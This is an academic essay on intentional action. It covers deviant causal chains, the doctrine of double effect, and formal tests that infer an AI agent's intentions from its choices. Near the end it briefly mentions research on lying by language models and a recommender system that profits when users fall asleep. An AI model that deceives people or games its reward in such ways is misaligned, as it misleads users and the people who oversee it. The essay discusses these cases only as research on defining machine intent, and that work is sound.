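Davidson invented the standard case against the obvious answer. In the version Shepherd discusses, a climber is holding another man on a rope and forms the intention to kill him by letting go. The intention unnerves the climber so badly that he loses his hold, and the other man falls.

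If "carrying out" an intention just means acting because of it, the climber is a murderer, because his intention caused him to let go and his letting go caused the death. Requiring the death to go according to plan would exclude Chisholm's nephew, who killed on the wrong road and at the wrong moment. It wouldn't exclude the climber, because he planned that the man would fall when he let go of the rope, and that is what happened.

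Pears, in *The Appropiate Causation of Intentional Basic Actions*, explains why the plan is no help here. In his example, a resentful servant wants to break the vase he is carrying, and the thought makes him so nervous that he drops it and it smashes on the tiles. Pears separates what happens after a bodily movement from what happens between the intention and the movement, a region he calls "the vestibule of agency".

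After the movement, we can compare events with the plan. Suppose a gunman shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise gives the man a fatal heart attack. The gunman planned to kill him with the bullet, not the noise, and Pears is unsure whether to deny that he killed intentionally or only to qualify the statement. But events do not always have to match the plan for a result to be intentional. Suppose a field gun's shells drift to the right, and its gunsight corrects for this. A gunner who has never heard of drift believes that he is pointing the barrel straight at the target and that the shell flies straight. Both beliefs are false, but he still hits the target intentionally.

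Inside the vestibule, there is no detailed plan to compare with what happened. Someone who pulls a trigger does not plan to send a particular impulse down a particular nerve. At most, he intends to send whatever impulse will move his finger. The servant's and the climber's plans did not cover nerves and muscles, so nothing that went wrong there could have departed from them.

Alvin Goldman concluded that philosophers can leave it to scientists to find out how desires and beliefs normally cause movements. Pears calls this "psychological feudalism", because it treats the bodily machinery as serfs whose work has no bearing on the lives of those above them. He replies that we can tell, without knowing any physiology, that the servant did not drop the vase intentionally. This seems right. A jury that believed the climber's story would acquit him of murder without hearing from a neurologist, so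 what the jurors rely on is already part of the ordinary notion of intentional action.

### Would a different intention have made a difference?

The climber's hands seem not to have been responding to *what* he intended. John Bishop requires the causal link to be sensitive, meaning that in a wide range of cases, if the agent had intended something different, his movements would have differed to match. The climber fails this test because he would still have panicked and dropped the man if he had intended to let go only after counting to ten, or to lower him gently on to a ledge. The actor who shoots his colleague passes it, because he would have aimed elsewhere if he had intended to hit someone else.

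The sensitivity requirement has trouble with crude abilities. In an example from Scott Sehon, a baseball pitcher means to move his arm at 70 miles an hour and does so, but he would have moved it at the same speed if he had meant to move it at 69 or 71. This refutes the strictest version of the requirement, which Christopher Peacocke held, on which every difference in the intention corresponds to a difference in the movement. Speaking of ranges of speed could fix that, so Erasmus Mayr imagines a man who can wiggle his ears but has no choice about how. A second man can't wiggle his ears, but this once his intention to do so sets off a freak twitch. Neither man's ears would have moved without the intention, and a more detailed intention wouldn't have changed either movement. So either both men meet the sensitivity requirement or neither does, though only the first wiggled his ears intentionally.

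Shepherd adds a case that supports the same conclusion. Someone may be able to carry out her actual plan in many different conditions, yet be unable to carry out any slightly different plan. She still seems to be in control of what she is doing. If she is, we shouldn't judge her control by what she would have done with other intentions.

### Guidance by attention

The climber's intention sets off a panic and then plays no further part, whereas a murderer's intention guides his movements until the killing is done. Wayne Wu has tried to explain this guidance. At any moment, a person could respond to many things in many ways, and Wu calls the need to pair one target with one response the "many-many problem". An intention solves it by directing attention to the thing the person means to act on. A creature with only one possible response to one possible target would never face the problem, and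 Wu thinks its behaviour would be mere reflex. The climber has not selected a response in this way, so he does not let go intentionally.

But Wu requires the intention to direct "appropriate" couplings of attention and movement, and Shepherd asks what "appropriate" adds. If some couplings are inappropriate, we need to know which, and the problem of deviance remains unsolved. If all of them are appropriate, the word adds nothing, and deviant cases meet the requirement. We can change the climber's story to make such a case, so that the thought of killing fixes his attention on his fingers and he stares at them in horror until they open. His intention directs his attention, and his attention plays a part in his letting go, but he does not murder anybody.

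Attention may not be necessary either. Pavese (2022) observes in *Practical Knowledge First* that someone can intentionally leave the dishes unwashed for a whole afternoon without attending to them. A defender of the action-first view will say that "guidance" is not an explanation, because being guided by an intention to let go, in the sense that excludes every kind of panic, just is letting go intentionally.

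### Shepherd's account of control

Shepherd thinks that Goldman and Wu look too closely at the machinery. In his view, what makes a causal route non-deviant is how it performs across situations like the actual one, and any sort of machinery might perform well. An agent has control over some behaviour if she can repeatedly and flexibly bring it into line with her plan. Her behaviour on a particular occasion is then non-deviantly caused if three things hold:

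- It matches her plan about as well as her behaviour normally does in such circumstances.
- The causal route it took leads to that degree of match often enough in such circumstances.
- The plan is among its causes.

We can apply this to the climber with invented figures, using a hundred versions of the moment on the cliff that differ slightly in the wind, his footing and the lie of the rope. When he calmly decides to let go, his hand opens in 98 of them. When he panics, he usually freezes or clutches the rope, and he drops it in only 10. Panic is an unreliable way of getting the rope dropped, so the fall is deviant even though he planned it. The account also distinguishes Mayr's two men, since only one of them can wiggle his ears again tomorrow. Shepherd doesn't require a one-to-one match between intention and movement, so the pitcher isn't a counterexample.

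Unlikely successes look like a problem for this. Suppose a poor marksman fires at his colleague from the back of the theatre, with a 4 per cent chance of hitting him, and kills him. He is surely a murderer, yet a shot like his causes death less often than the climber's panic does. Pears gives a similar example of a gunman who aims a ricochet off the wall of a gully and, by great luck, hits his enemy in the heart. Pears thinks the gunman killed intentionally, provided we add that the shot was lucky.

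Shepherd considers a success rate of 4 per cent and replies that sometimes the best anyone can do is put herself in a position to succeed. If the hits and misses come about by the same route, both are non-deviant, and only the success is lucky. This is hard to reconcile with his requirement that the route succeed often enough. He has a better answer in his claim that we can assess the parts of a plan separately. A poor marksman raises the gun and pulls the trigger as planned nearly every time. Luck affects only what happens after the bullet leaves the barrel, whereas the climber's luck lies entirely in letting go.

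Cases in which success is too easy are harder for Shepherd. Suppose the climber's grip is so weak that anything he does, even breathing in heavily, will make him lose the rope. Now he panics and drops the other man in all hundred versions. Shepherd first answers that the climber may have planned to let go in a particular way, in which case he hasn't followed his plan. For the stronger version of the objection, Shepherd discusses an angel balanced on the head of a pin, whose intentions produce only random movements. The angel intends only to make itself fall, and any movement will do that. Shepherd accepts that whatever the angel does is non-deviantly caused, because it may take any route to success, however many there are.

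That may be tolerable for angels, but it is harder to accept for a frightened man with a weak grip whose whole plan was to let go. He could truthfully tell a court that the rope slipped before he had done anything. Davidson's own climber may be such a case. Shepherd says that we must start from the agent's actual condition, including how anxious he is, before we ask what would happen in similar circumstances. If we hold fixed how terrified the climber is and how wet his palms are, he may well drop the rope nearly every time. To get the right answer, we have to describe him as he was before he panicked. A critic will suspect that we choose this starting point because we already know that he didn't let go on purpose.

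Sehon raises a related objection to Jesús Aguilar, who also appeals to reliability. Sehon says that "reliable" here means reliable at achieving a goal, and so presupposes the purposive notion that causalists were supposed to explain. Shepherd replies that his own test is to hold the plan fixed and count how often behaviour matches it, without assuming anything about what the agent has reason to do. This seems to answer Sehon's objection, but the worry about how we choose the range of circumstances remains.

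O'Brien objects that this kind of explanation is circular. If someone acts because he intends to raise his arm, we need to know what raising an arm is before we can say what he intends, and raising an arm is an action. Shepherd replies that a plan needn't mention actions. It may be a plan to get hold of an object or to produce a stable pattern of behaviour. This reply works rather well for murder, because a plan can aim at someone's being dead, which is a state of affairs and not an action.

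### Knowing what you are doing

Pavese starts from the observation that people who act intentionally generally know what they are doing. A clown who tumbles for the audience knows that he is tumbling, while a klutz who trips does not. This would sound circular if the clown had to know that he is tumbling *intentionally*, so Pavese leaves that word out.

One of her other reasons for taking it out is an argument by Juan Piñeros Glasscock, in which Sisyphus has to mop the floors of the underworld with river water that is clean at noon and filthy by midnight. The argument assumes that anyone who cleans intentionally knows that he is cleaning intentionally, and that anyone who knows he is in some condition is still in it in very similar situations. At noon, Sisyphus is cleaning intentionally and knows it, so he is still cleaning intentionally a moment later. Repeating this reasoning implies that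 he is still cleaning intentionally at midnight, when he is in fact making the floors dirtier. If he need only know that he is *cleaning*, it follows that he is cleaning a moment later but not that he is doing so intentionally, so the reasoning can't be repeated.

Knowing what one is doing is not enough, however, because the klutz may realise halfway down that he is tumbling. Pavese considers adding that the knowledge must come from knowing how to do the thing. But a professional clown might trip over his long trousers on the way to the stage and recognise, thanks to his training, that he is tumbling. So she also requires a purpose. On her account, a person performs an action intentionally if and only if, while performing it, he knows that he is doing something *in order to* perform it, and knows this in virtue of knowing how to perform it. The clown is not moving his legs in order to tumble,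 and the climber is not trembling in order to drop anybody, so neither can know that he is.

The account also covers unlikely successes. A great batter who hits a home run may not know, as he swings, that the ball will leave the field, but he knows that he is swinging in order to hit it there. For full control, Pavese also requires the batter to know at each stage that he is doing this part in order to go on to the next.

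Pavese doesn't discuss Chisholm's nephew, who presents a difficulty for her formula. He is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and he knows this, we may suppose, because he knows how to kill people. On the way he hits and kills his uncle without knowing who it is. The formula as it stands implies that he kills his uncle intentionally. Pavese could avoid this by requiring him to know what he is doing at every stage, but that would also exclude the batter, who doesn't know that he is hitting a home run. She would have to say which gaps in knowledge matter, and the obvious answer is that a gap matters when the killer doesn't bring about the death by carrying out his plan.

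A more basic problem is that the words "in order to" already separate the murderer from the climber, before knowledge comes into it. A person can know that he is loosening his grip in order to drop someone only if he is in fact loosening it for that purpose. Pavese herself suggests that doing one thing in order to do another requires an intention that governs the performance, and that anyone with such an intention is plausibly acting intentionally.

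Pears raised this kind of objection long before, using a line from Bishop Butler: "knowledge presupposes truth, and cannot, therefore, constitute it". The servant who dropped the vase may know that his trembling was to blame, but this must already be true for him to know it. He might even be unsure how much was the trembling and how much was his own doing, and there would still be a real difference between the two.

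Even if Pavese's account succeeded, it would not support the factoring view. She explains intentional action by what the agent *knows* he is doing, and nobody can know that he is loosening his grip unless he is loosening it. The mental element in her account therefore already includes part of the outcome. And if Williamson is right that knowledge is prime, she has explained one prime condition by another.

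### Which claim survives

The claim that murder is not a conjunction of an inner condition and an outer one withstands all the objections. Causalists can accept it without giving up any of their view, since it only puts murder in the same class as driving lawfully.

No one has proved that murder cannot be analysed, but attempts to analyse it have not gone well. The accounts that exclude the climber tend to rely on a phrase, such as "appropriate" or "in order to", that we seem to apply by already recognising intentional action. Shepherd's account relies on this least. His problem with the weak grip is mostly that his answer, though definite, looks wrong, which is a less serious fault than circularity and may yet be fixed. He also says that he is building a better concept rather than analysing the ordinary one, so he can accept a few odd verdicts. But Holton is discussing the concept that jurors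 and legislators already have, and an improved substitute would not show that this concept has a definition.

The claim that murder is metaphysically basic, with no parts that make it what it is, has the least support. The climber case shows that an intention, a letting go and a death can all be present without a murder, but it gives no reason to think that these are not parts of a murder when there is one. Shepherd says that action is made of control and a plan. John Hyman attributes the whole difficulty to a thin theory of causation, and thinks it would disappear if we took causes to be things exercising their powers. If he is right, a kind of causing may well be basic, rather than murder itself.

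A causalist does not have to offer a definition. Shepherd's minimal causalist claim is that some causal condition is necessary for acting intentionally, and Myles Brand, one of the best-known causalists, rejected the project of building actions out of things that are not actions. On this modest view, the actor's intention is a real part of his crime and a cause of his colleague's death, even if nobody ever works out exactly how the intention has to cause the death.

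## Whether an intention can be varied while the action stays the same

If a murderer's intention is a separate part of his crime, we should be able to change it and leave everything else alone. Moral philosophers often try to keep an action the same and change only the intention behind it, to see whether their verdict changes. Holton thinks nobody can carry out this test on murder, because changing the intention changes the action too.

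A standard pair of cases involves two doctors. Each has a dying patient who is in agony and begs for relief, and only a lethal dose of morphine will stop the pain. The relieving doctor injects it to stop the pain, knowing that her patient will die. The vengeful doctor injects the same dose because she hates her patient and wants him dead. In both cases, the patient stops suffering and dies.

According to the doctrine of double effect, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to intend the same harm as an end or a means. The harm must also be unavoidable and in proportion to the good. The doctrine therefore allows the relieving doctor to inject the morphine but forbids the vengeful doctor from injecting it. Most moral philosophers once accepted that intention matters in this way, but according to *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism,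 and War* (McMahan, 2009), this was probably a minority view by the time the paper was published.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, a leading critic of the doctrine, imagines a doctor asking a hospital official whether she may give the lethal dose. The official replies that he can't tell until he knows what she would intend by it. Thomson finds this absurd, because the answer should depend on the patient's condition and wishes. She applies the same reasoning to a doctor who wants revenge. If no other doctor is available, forbidding this one to act would leave the patient in agony. The desire for revenge shows that the doctor is a bad person, but Thomson thinks it is no reason against the injection.

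In the first half of *Intention and Permissibility*, written with Dancy, T. M. Scanlon explains why people might confuse these two judgements. We can use a moral principle beforehand to decide what to do, or afterwards to criticise how someone decided. Suppose a man breaks a promise for money. Afterwards we may say that he was wrong to treat the money as a good enough reason. But breaking the promise was wrong because he had made it, and he could have known that before he formed any intention. Similarly, the reasons for and against giving the morphine are the same for both doctors.

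Scanlon accepts that intentions sometimes matter. If a man tells a friend about his plans to run for office, it would be wrong for her to keep listening while secretly intending to run for the same post. Scanlon thinks this is wrong because the man is talking under a false understanding, so her intention matters only indirectly. He leaves open whether an intention itself ever makes an act wrong.

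Liao (2012), in *Intentions and Moral Permissibility*, objects that the cases used against the doctrine contain confounding factors. In the doctors' case, the patient wants the drug and may be better off dead, so perhaps we see no difference between the injections only because death is hardly a harm here. Scanlon anticipates this worry with a wartime example. A commander asks the prime minister to approve a raid that would destroy a munitions factory, kill civilians nearby and weaken public support for the war. The prime minister would not reply that approval depends on which of these effects the commander intended.

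### Taking the intention away from a murder

Holton (2017), in *We don't torture*, argues that both sides of this debate wrongly assume that we can pick out an action without mentioning the intention behind it. But many moral judgements use intentional-action concepts, such as murder and torture. Holton's rough test for such a concept is whether adding "unintentionally" makes the sentence baffling, as in "she unintentionally murdered him". Killing is not such a concept, since "she unintentionally killed him" makes sense.

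Suppose the vengeful doctor murdered her patient. To run the test, we replace her desire for his death with a desire to relieve his pain. She is then no longer murdering him, so we have changed the action too. If our verdict also changes, we can't treat the two cases as the same action done with different intentions. Holton concludes that holding the action fixed while varying the intention is "not in general possible".

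Thomson could deny that the vengeful doctor is a murderer. Holton replies that a prosecutor with compelling evidence that she acted only from revenge ought to charge her with murder, and that the charge would be based on what she did, not on her character. But if the patient's agony and his request justify the injection, it is not murder, and the doctor has done something permissible from a horrible motive. So calling the injection murder assumes that it was not justified, which Thomson disputes.

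Holton does not think murder is wrong by definition. He thinks committing one might be right if a perverse god would otherwise destroy the rest of humanity. But he also says that killing in necessary self-defence is not murder, so he accepts that some justifications prevent a killing from being murder. He still needs to explain why the relief of agony can't be such a justification when the doctor doesn't care about it.

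But his point about the test does not depend on the doctors. If we change what the actor had in mind, so that he merely forgot to check the pistol instead of planning to shoot his colleague, the shooting is no longer murder, and Thomson can agree with that.

### Murders, killings and movements

The doctrine's defenders do not have to hold *murder* fixed. McMahan, who is one of them, says that a wrongful intention can make an act impermissible even if the same act would be permissible with an acceptable intention. He adds that the two acts need only involve the same physical movements and have the same consequences. We therefore have at least three things we could hold fixed:

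| What stays the same | What can vary | What the test can show |
|---|---|---|
| The act described as a murder | The murderer's further purpose, but not the intention that murder requires | Whether a motive such as greed or revenge changes the verdict on a murder |
| The act described as a killing | Whether the killer intended the death | Whether intending a death changes the verdict on a killing, if the cases are otherwise alike |
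| The movements and their consequences | Whatever the person had in mind | Whether a state of mind changes the verdict when the visible facts are the same |

We can vary some of a murderer's intentions. The actor could have murdered his colleague to get his part or to settle a grudge, and in English law it would still be murder if he had intended only to cause serious injury. But we can't find out whether murderous intentions matter by comparing two murders, because both involve such an intention.

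Describing the act as a killing solves this problem, since both doctors killed their patients. But killings differ in many other ways. The verdict on the relieving doctor would differ from the verdict on someone who poisons a healthy man, but the reason might be the victim's health or lack of consent. We would have to match the cases in all these respects before attributing the difference in verdicts to intention.

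McMahan's formulation already includes much of this matching. The three stage shootings have matching movements and consequences, yet only one was murder. So the test can work when we hold these fixed, and it shows that a state of mind can change the legal verdict. Holton has shown that people who use the test should say what they are holding fixed, but not that the test is useless. Thomson and Scanlon could restate their arguments as claims about injections and bombings, without mentioning murder.

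Matched movements can make intentions seem less important than they are. The two doctors' movements match only because everything goes as each of them hoped. If the morphine stopped the pain and the patient survived, the doctor who wanted to relieve pain would put the syringe away, while the vengeful doctor would prepare another dose.

The test also cannot settle whether an action is made up of movements and an intention, because two explanations fit the different verdicts on the stage shootings. On the factoring view, the verdicts differ because we changed the intention and kept the movements the same. A defender of the action-first view would say that we replaced one action with another that looks the same from outside.

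### How many things the doctor did

Whether the action stays the same also depends on how we count actions. By pressing a plunger, the vengeful doctor injects morphine, kills her patient and takes her revenge. Anscombe and Davidson would say she performs one action, which we can describe in four ways. Alvin Goldman would count four acts, because pressing, injecting, killing and taking revenge are different properties that she exemplifies.

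Each way of counting actions has an awkward result. Suppose the patient dies at one o'clock. If the killing was the injection, as Davidson holds, it was over by noon, so the doctor killed him an hour before he died. Davidson's supporters can reply that nobody could *call* it a killing at noon, much as nobody can call a birth "the birth of a prime minister" until decades later. Goldman avoids this problem, but he has to say that a doctor who moved her thumb once performed a great many acts.

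If the vengeful doctor is a murderer, Goldman would say that both doctors performed an act of injecting and an act of killing, but only the vengeful one also performed an act of murder. We can change the intention without changing the first two acts, but not without changing the third. Davidson would say that each doctor performed a single action, and that "murder" applies only to the vengeful doctor's action because of what caused it. Goldman and Davidson can both accept the same results from the test, provided we specify which act or description we mean.

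Cavanaugh (2016), in *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect*, suggests that Thomson finds it easy to set intention aside because her notion of an action never included it. In one of her examples, a man comes home and flips a light switch, and a freak series of coincidences causes a flash of electricity that badly burns his neighbour. Thomson says that he ought not to have flipped the switch, although nobody could have predicted the result. Anscombe imagines being tied up like a parcel, accidentally rolling down a hill and knocking someone into the path of a vehicle. She denies that this would be a human action on her part.

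Cavanaugh sides with Anscombe. If intention is part of what makes something an action, we should expect it to help make the action good or bad. This expectation is reasonable but, as Cavanaugh acknowledges, not a proof, because someone could hold that every action involves an intention and still judge actions only by their consequences.

#### Could the murder have happened without the intention?

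Every murder involves a murderous intention, but it doesn't follow that the event that was a murder couldn't have happened without one. Similarly, every widow has been married, but a woman who is a widow might have stayed single all her life. She would have been the same woman without being a widow. Perhaps the event that was a murder could likewise have happened without the intention, in which case it would not have been a murder.

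Whether the doctor's injection could have happened without her intention depends on what is essential to an event. If an event could not have had different causes, and her intention caused the injection, then that particular injection could not have happened without it. If an event could have had different causes, the injection might still have happened. Goldman can say that the injecting might have happened without the intention but the murdering could not have, because the murdering is by its nature an instance of murder. If Lavin is right that a purpose unites the stages of an action, a doctor with another purpose would be performing a different action, however similar her movements were.

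It is hard to choose between these answers, but we can apply the test without doing so. The two doctors are different people, so we were always comparing two events. The events only have to be alike in the respects we hold fixed.

### Types of act and particular acts

Some defenders of the doctrine think Thomson has misread it. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, relies on the difference between a type of act, such as giving a dying patient morphine, and particular acts of that type. Frugé (2019) explains in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect* that FitzPatrick considers an act permissible if there is a good enough justification for doing that type of thing, and someone could act on this justification without intending harm. A good doctor could give the morphine simply to relieve pain, so the vengeful doctor's injection is also permissible,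 although she acts badly in giving it.

FitzPatrick thus agrees with Thomson about both doctors but still gives intention a role. Suppose the only available drug ends pain only by killing the patient. Nobody could give it to end the pain without intending the death, so the justification for giving morphine does not apply. We would miss this if we compared only the two doctors, because the verdict on them is the same. The test can show whether an agent's *actual* intention makes a difference, but an intention can also matter because any justification of the act would involve it.

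The philosopher Frances Kamm thinks that a doctor may sometimes give the lethal drug too. If death is a lesser evil for the patient than continued pain, a doctor may cause it as a side effect of relieving the pain. Doctors may also cause other lesser evils on purpose, such as temporary pain that prevents a permanent coma. Kamm argues that death, when it is the lesser evil, is morally no different from these, so a doctor may cause it on purpose if nothing else will stop the pain. Anyone who thinks that taking a life is a special kind of harm will reject this comparison.

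Frugé also argues against FitzPatrick that if an act is permissible because someone *could* do it with a good intention, it should also be impermissible because someone could do it with a bad one. The morphine injection would then be both. But FitzPatrick can reply that one adequate justification is enough, and that a bad reason does not cancel it. Feeding a child, for example, is not wrong just because someone could do it for a wicked reason.

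Matthew Hanser defends the more traditional claim that the agent's actual reasons matter. *Intention and permissibility* (Saemi 2009) describes Hanser's distinction between whether a type of act, such as injecting morphine, is permissible and whether a doctor acted permissibly in injecting it on a particular occasion. For Hanser, a person acts permissibly only if the reasons she acts on justify what she does. The doctor who injects morphine to relieve pain meets this condition, but the vengeful doctor does not, even though a good reason was available to her.

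Saemi objects that this would make it impermissible for a man who believes in voodoo to stick pins in a doll in order to kill his enemy, even though doing so is harmless. In an example from Thomson, the act is beneficial. Alfred wants his dying wife to die sooner and buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson says Alfred may surely give it to her.

McMahan thinks it would be impermissible for Alfred to give her the cure with the intention of killing her. But he also thinks we should encourage Alfred to go ahead, at least if the cure is so expensive that we could not demand that he give it up. He thinks we must avoid acting wrongly ourselves, but have much less reason to stop other people from acting with bad intentions when the results are good. This also answers Thomson's worry about the patient left in agony, because the hospital official can let the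 vengeful doctor give the injection even if she acts impermissibly by giving it. Holton would have the official find a compassionate doctor if he can.

The answer is coherent, but it brings McMahan closer to Thomson than he may appear. They agree that the patient should get the morphine, that the doctor's motive is wicked and that the official may let her proceed. Their remaining disagreement is about whether to say that she "acted impermissibly" or only that she acted from a terrible motive. This difference may matter to the doctor, but it has little effect on what anybody should do for the patient.

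### Why someone might need to look inward

In his lecture, Holton also gives a different reply to Thomson, based on temptation. He thinks people judge badly when tempted, so they do better to rely on earlier resolutions. He cites an experiment in which dieters who planned to immediately freeze any leftovers lost more weight than those who only had the goal of losing weight. The benefit disappeared when they added "because I want to remain slim" to the plan. Holton thinks the added words reminded them of their reason and led them to look for exceptions.

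Holton's main example is torture. After 2001, lawyers in the Bush administration defined it so narrowly that physical pain counted only if it was like the pain of organ failure or death. Holton thinks the administration had persuaded itself that the old rules did not apply to a new kind of enemy. A firm resolution not to torture might have prevented this, even if torture could be justified in an imaginable emergency.

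Holton argues that such a resolution has to use an intentional-action concept. If interrogators resolve to treat detainees as well as circumstances permit, they can always blame the circumstances. If they resolve not to use particular techniques, they can invent new ones. They can't resolve never to cause pain or humiliation, because detention itself can be humiliating and some necessary medical treatment hurts. They need to rule out torture. Similarly, the relieving doctor can resolve never to murder a patient, but she can't resolve never to kill one if she is willing to give the morphine. To keep her resolution, she may have to ask herself why she is giving it.

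This is a good reply to the charge that consulting one's own intentions is absurd, but Holton admits that it does not show that intentions make acts right or wrong. A smoke alarm is useful because it detects fires, even though it doesn't cause them. Similarly, an intentional-action concept might be a reliable guide to wrongdoing without explaining why an act is wrong. Holton also admits that the evidence about resolutions in serious moral cases is thin.

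Holton expects intention to matter little where no established concept applies, as in some disputes about euthanasia. If the second doctor had wanted to kill her patient out of mercy instead of revenge, he would see little moral difference between her and the doctor who meant to relieve pain.

### Whether we can choose our intentions

In his later book *Moral Dimensions*, which McMahan quotes, Scanlon also argues that permissibility concerns which options a person may choose. The vengeful doctor can choose whether to inject the morphine. But if her patient's suffering means nothing to her, she cannot simply choose to see it as a reason, so injecting the morphine *in order to relieve his pain* is not a further option for her. If injecting it from revenge is forbidden, her only permissible option is to leave him in agony.

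McMahan replies with the example of a man who could save a stranger's life by making a trivial sacrifice. The man would gain nothing by it, so his only reason to help is that the stranger would otherwise die, and he is indifferent to that. Scanlon's reasoning implies that he can't choose to act on this reason, and so can't choose to save her. He would then do nothing wrong by letting her die, which is hard to believe. McMahan thinks responsible people can deliberate about which reasons are good and decide to act on them, even if they can't adopt a reason at will.

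In *reasons as construals*, Pruss (2020) reconstructs Scanlon's argument as two claims, that we do not choose which reasons we take ourselves to have, and that someone who acts rationally acts for *all* the reasons she takes herself to have. Pruss suspects that "reasons I take myself to have" means different things in the two claims. A doctor might believe that she has a reason to relieve her patient's pain and also a reason to take revenge on him, but it is not obvious that she has to act on both.

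Cavanaugh concedes that the vengeful doctor cannot get rid of her hatred immediately, but points out that she could have avoided it earlier. She may have put herself in a position where she does wrong whether she injects or not. Thomas Aquinas thought this could happen to a man who must give alms but will give them only from vanity. Thomson denies that anyone can have two obligations that she cannot both meet. Even if Cavanaugh is right, the doctor still needs to know what to do now, and relieving the pain seems clearly better than refusing.

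Some philosophers accept Scanlon's conclusion but reject this argument for it. In *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, Markoč (2016) denies that intentions bear on permissibility in any basic way, but he finds flaws in both the argument about choice and the argument that it would be odd to consult our intentions. His own reason is that attempts to show that intentions matter have failed.

Even if Scanlon's argument about choice worked, it would not remove intention from the law of murder. The argument concerns the actor's decision whether to fire the pistol, while jurors have to say what he did when he fired it. They can't call it murder without a view about what he had in mind.

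## Tests that read an AI agent's intentions off its choices

Computer scientists have proposed finding out what a machine intended by asking what it would have chosen if its choice had made no difference to a particular outcome. A philosopher comparing two doctors doesn't need such a test, because the philosopher can stipulate what each doctor intended.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed version of this test. When an agent chooses one action over another, it intends to cause an outcome if the other action would have been just as good for the agent had that action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. For example, Alice waters her plants intending to make them grow, because she wouldn't bother if they were going to grow anyway.

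Suppose a delivery robot can take one of two routes. On route A it delivers a parcel and breaks a vase on the way, and on route B it does neither. The robot values a delivered parcel at 10 and is indifferent to vases, so it takes route A.

| What we guarantee under route B | Value of route A | Value of route B | Did the robot intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 | |
| The parcel arrives | 10 | 10 | Yes |
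| The vase breaks | 10 | 0 | No |

The robot took route A in order to deliver the parcel, because it would have no reason to prefer that route if the parcel were going to arrive anyway. It would still prefer route A if the vase were going to break anyway, so it did not take the route in order to break the vase.

Researchers have often avoided the question of what machines intend. Ward and colleagues mention a study of lying by language models that defined lying without intention because nobody had clearly defined intention for them. But people normally call a false statement a lie only if the speaker meant to deceive. A test that infers intention from behaviour could allow the definition to include it.

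### Earlier definitions

The test builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). They represent an agent's view of the world as a causal model, a list of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. They add the probabilities the agent assigns to different possibilities and the value, or utility, it places on each complete outcome.

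Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give an example that shows why the simple test needs refining. Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, and he plants a bomb at the table where they are about to have lunch. He would still plant it to kill one of them if the other were certain to die anyway, so the simple test implies that he intended neither death. Their refined test looks for the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason for acting if all of them were guaranteed. Here the set contains both deaths, so he intended both. If he cared only about killing Rufus, Sibella's death would not be in the set.

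We also have to decide which alternatives to compare with the action. Suppose a man can save two strangers and ruin his new shoes, save a third stranger and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. He values each life at 10, the ruined shoes at −10.5 and the trouble of helping at −1. The three options are worth 8.5, 9 and 0 to him, so he saves the third stranger. If we compare this only with doing nothing, we conclude that he intended to save a life. If we also compare it with saving two people, we conclude that he intended to spare his shoes as well. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including among the alternatives whatever society regards as the moral choice. People who disagree about what he ought to have done may then also disagree about what he intended.

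Whether someone counts as intending to kill can also depend on which variables the model includes. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. Someone can pull a lever to send it round a loop, where it will stop only because it hits a man on the track. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death, the person who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, she intends his death.

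Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define intending an action, as opposed to an outcome. The agent must have performed the action, had an alternative, and expected the action to turn out at least as well as any other option. They apply this to Davidson's climber, who is so upset by the thought of letting go of the rope that he lets go by accident. They argue that he did not intend to let go because he had no alternative by then. The verdict is right, but it depends on the modeler leaving "hold on" off the list of options. It is hard to see why a modeler would do that without already thinking that he did not let go on purpose.

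#### Ashton's legal definitions

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law instead. By his definition, an agent directly intends a result if it had a choice, was capable of observing the result, foresaw that its action could cause it, and aimed at it. The result does not have to be likely or even happen. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill, whether or not he hits anyone. This fits the factoring view, because a murderer and someone who tries to kill but fails can have the same mental element.

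Ashton allows courts to infer that an agent aimed at a result if it had an alternative that was less likely to cause that result. Taken literally, this would mean that the robot directly intended to break the vase, since route B was less likely to break it. Ashton defends the rule with the example of a man who knowingly points a loaded gun at someone's head and fires. But the gunman has no other obvious purpose, whereas the robot had a parcel to deliver.

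In a companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton considers a plane owner who bombs her own plane for the insurance. She values the payout at 100, a day's shopping at 1, and the passengers' deaths at a negative value *k*. Bombing the plane is worth 100 + *k* to her. If the insurers were going to pay anyway, she would go shopping instead and have 101, so she intended to get the payout. If the passengers were going to die anyway, she would still bomb the plane, because shopping would be worth only 1 + *k*, so she did not directly intend their deaths.

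Ashton therefore adds a definition of oblique intention. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if it thinks the probability of that side effect is above some high threshold, either given the action or given that the action achieves its purpose. The second alternative matters if the bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding, because the deaths are then unlikely overall but certain if the plan works. The definition would also cover the vase if the robot expected to break it.

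### The formal version

Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent intends to bring about only the best result it thinks its action might have. Ward and colleagues object with the example of a recommender system that receives a reward whenever its user watches something. The user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which brings the system even more reward. The definition implies that the system intends the user to watch only in the cases where he is asleep, although its recommendations make no difference then.

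To avoid this, Ward and colleagues ask about an outcome in a particular *setting*, meaning one way that all the random background facts could turn out. In slightly simplified notation, their main condition is:

𝔼[*U* | π] ≤ 𝔼[*U* | π′, with *Y* fixed as under π in *W*]

- π is the policy the agent follows, a rule that gives its choice for whatever it observes. π′ is another policy that it could have followed, taken from a chosen set of alternatives.
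- *U* is the agent's total utility.
- 𝔼 is the expected value, which is the average over all settings, weighted by how probable the agent thinks they are.
- *Y* is a set of variables. It includes the one we are asking about, such as whether the parcel arrives, and may include others.
- *W* specifies the settings in which we fix each variable in *Y*. In those settings, the variable takes the value it would have had under π, even though the agent is following π′.

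The left side is what the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if it got the outcomes in *Y* anyway. For the robot, both sides equal 10 when *Y* contains only the parcel's arrival.

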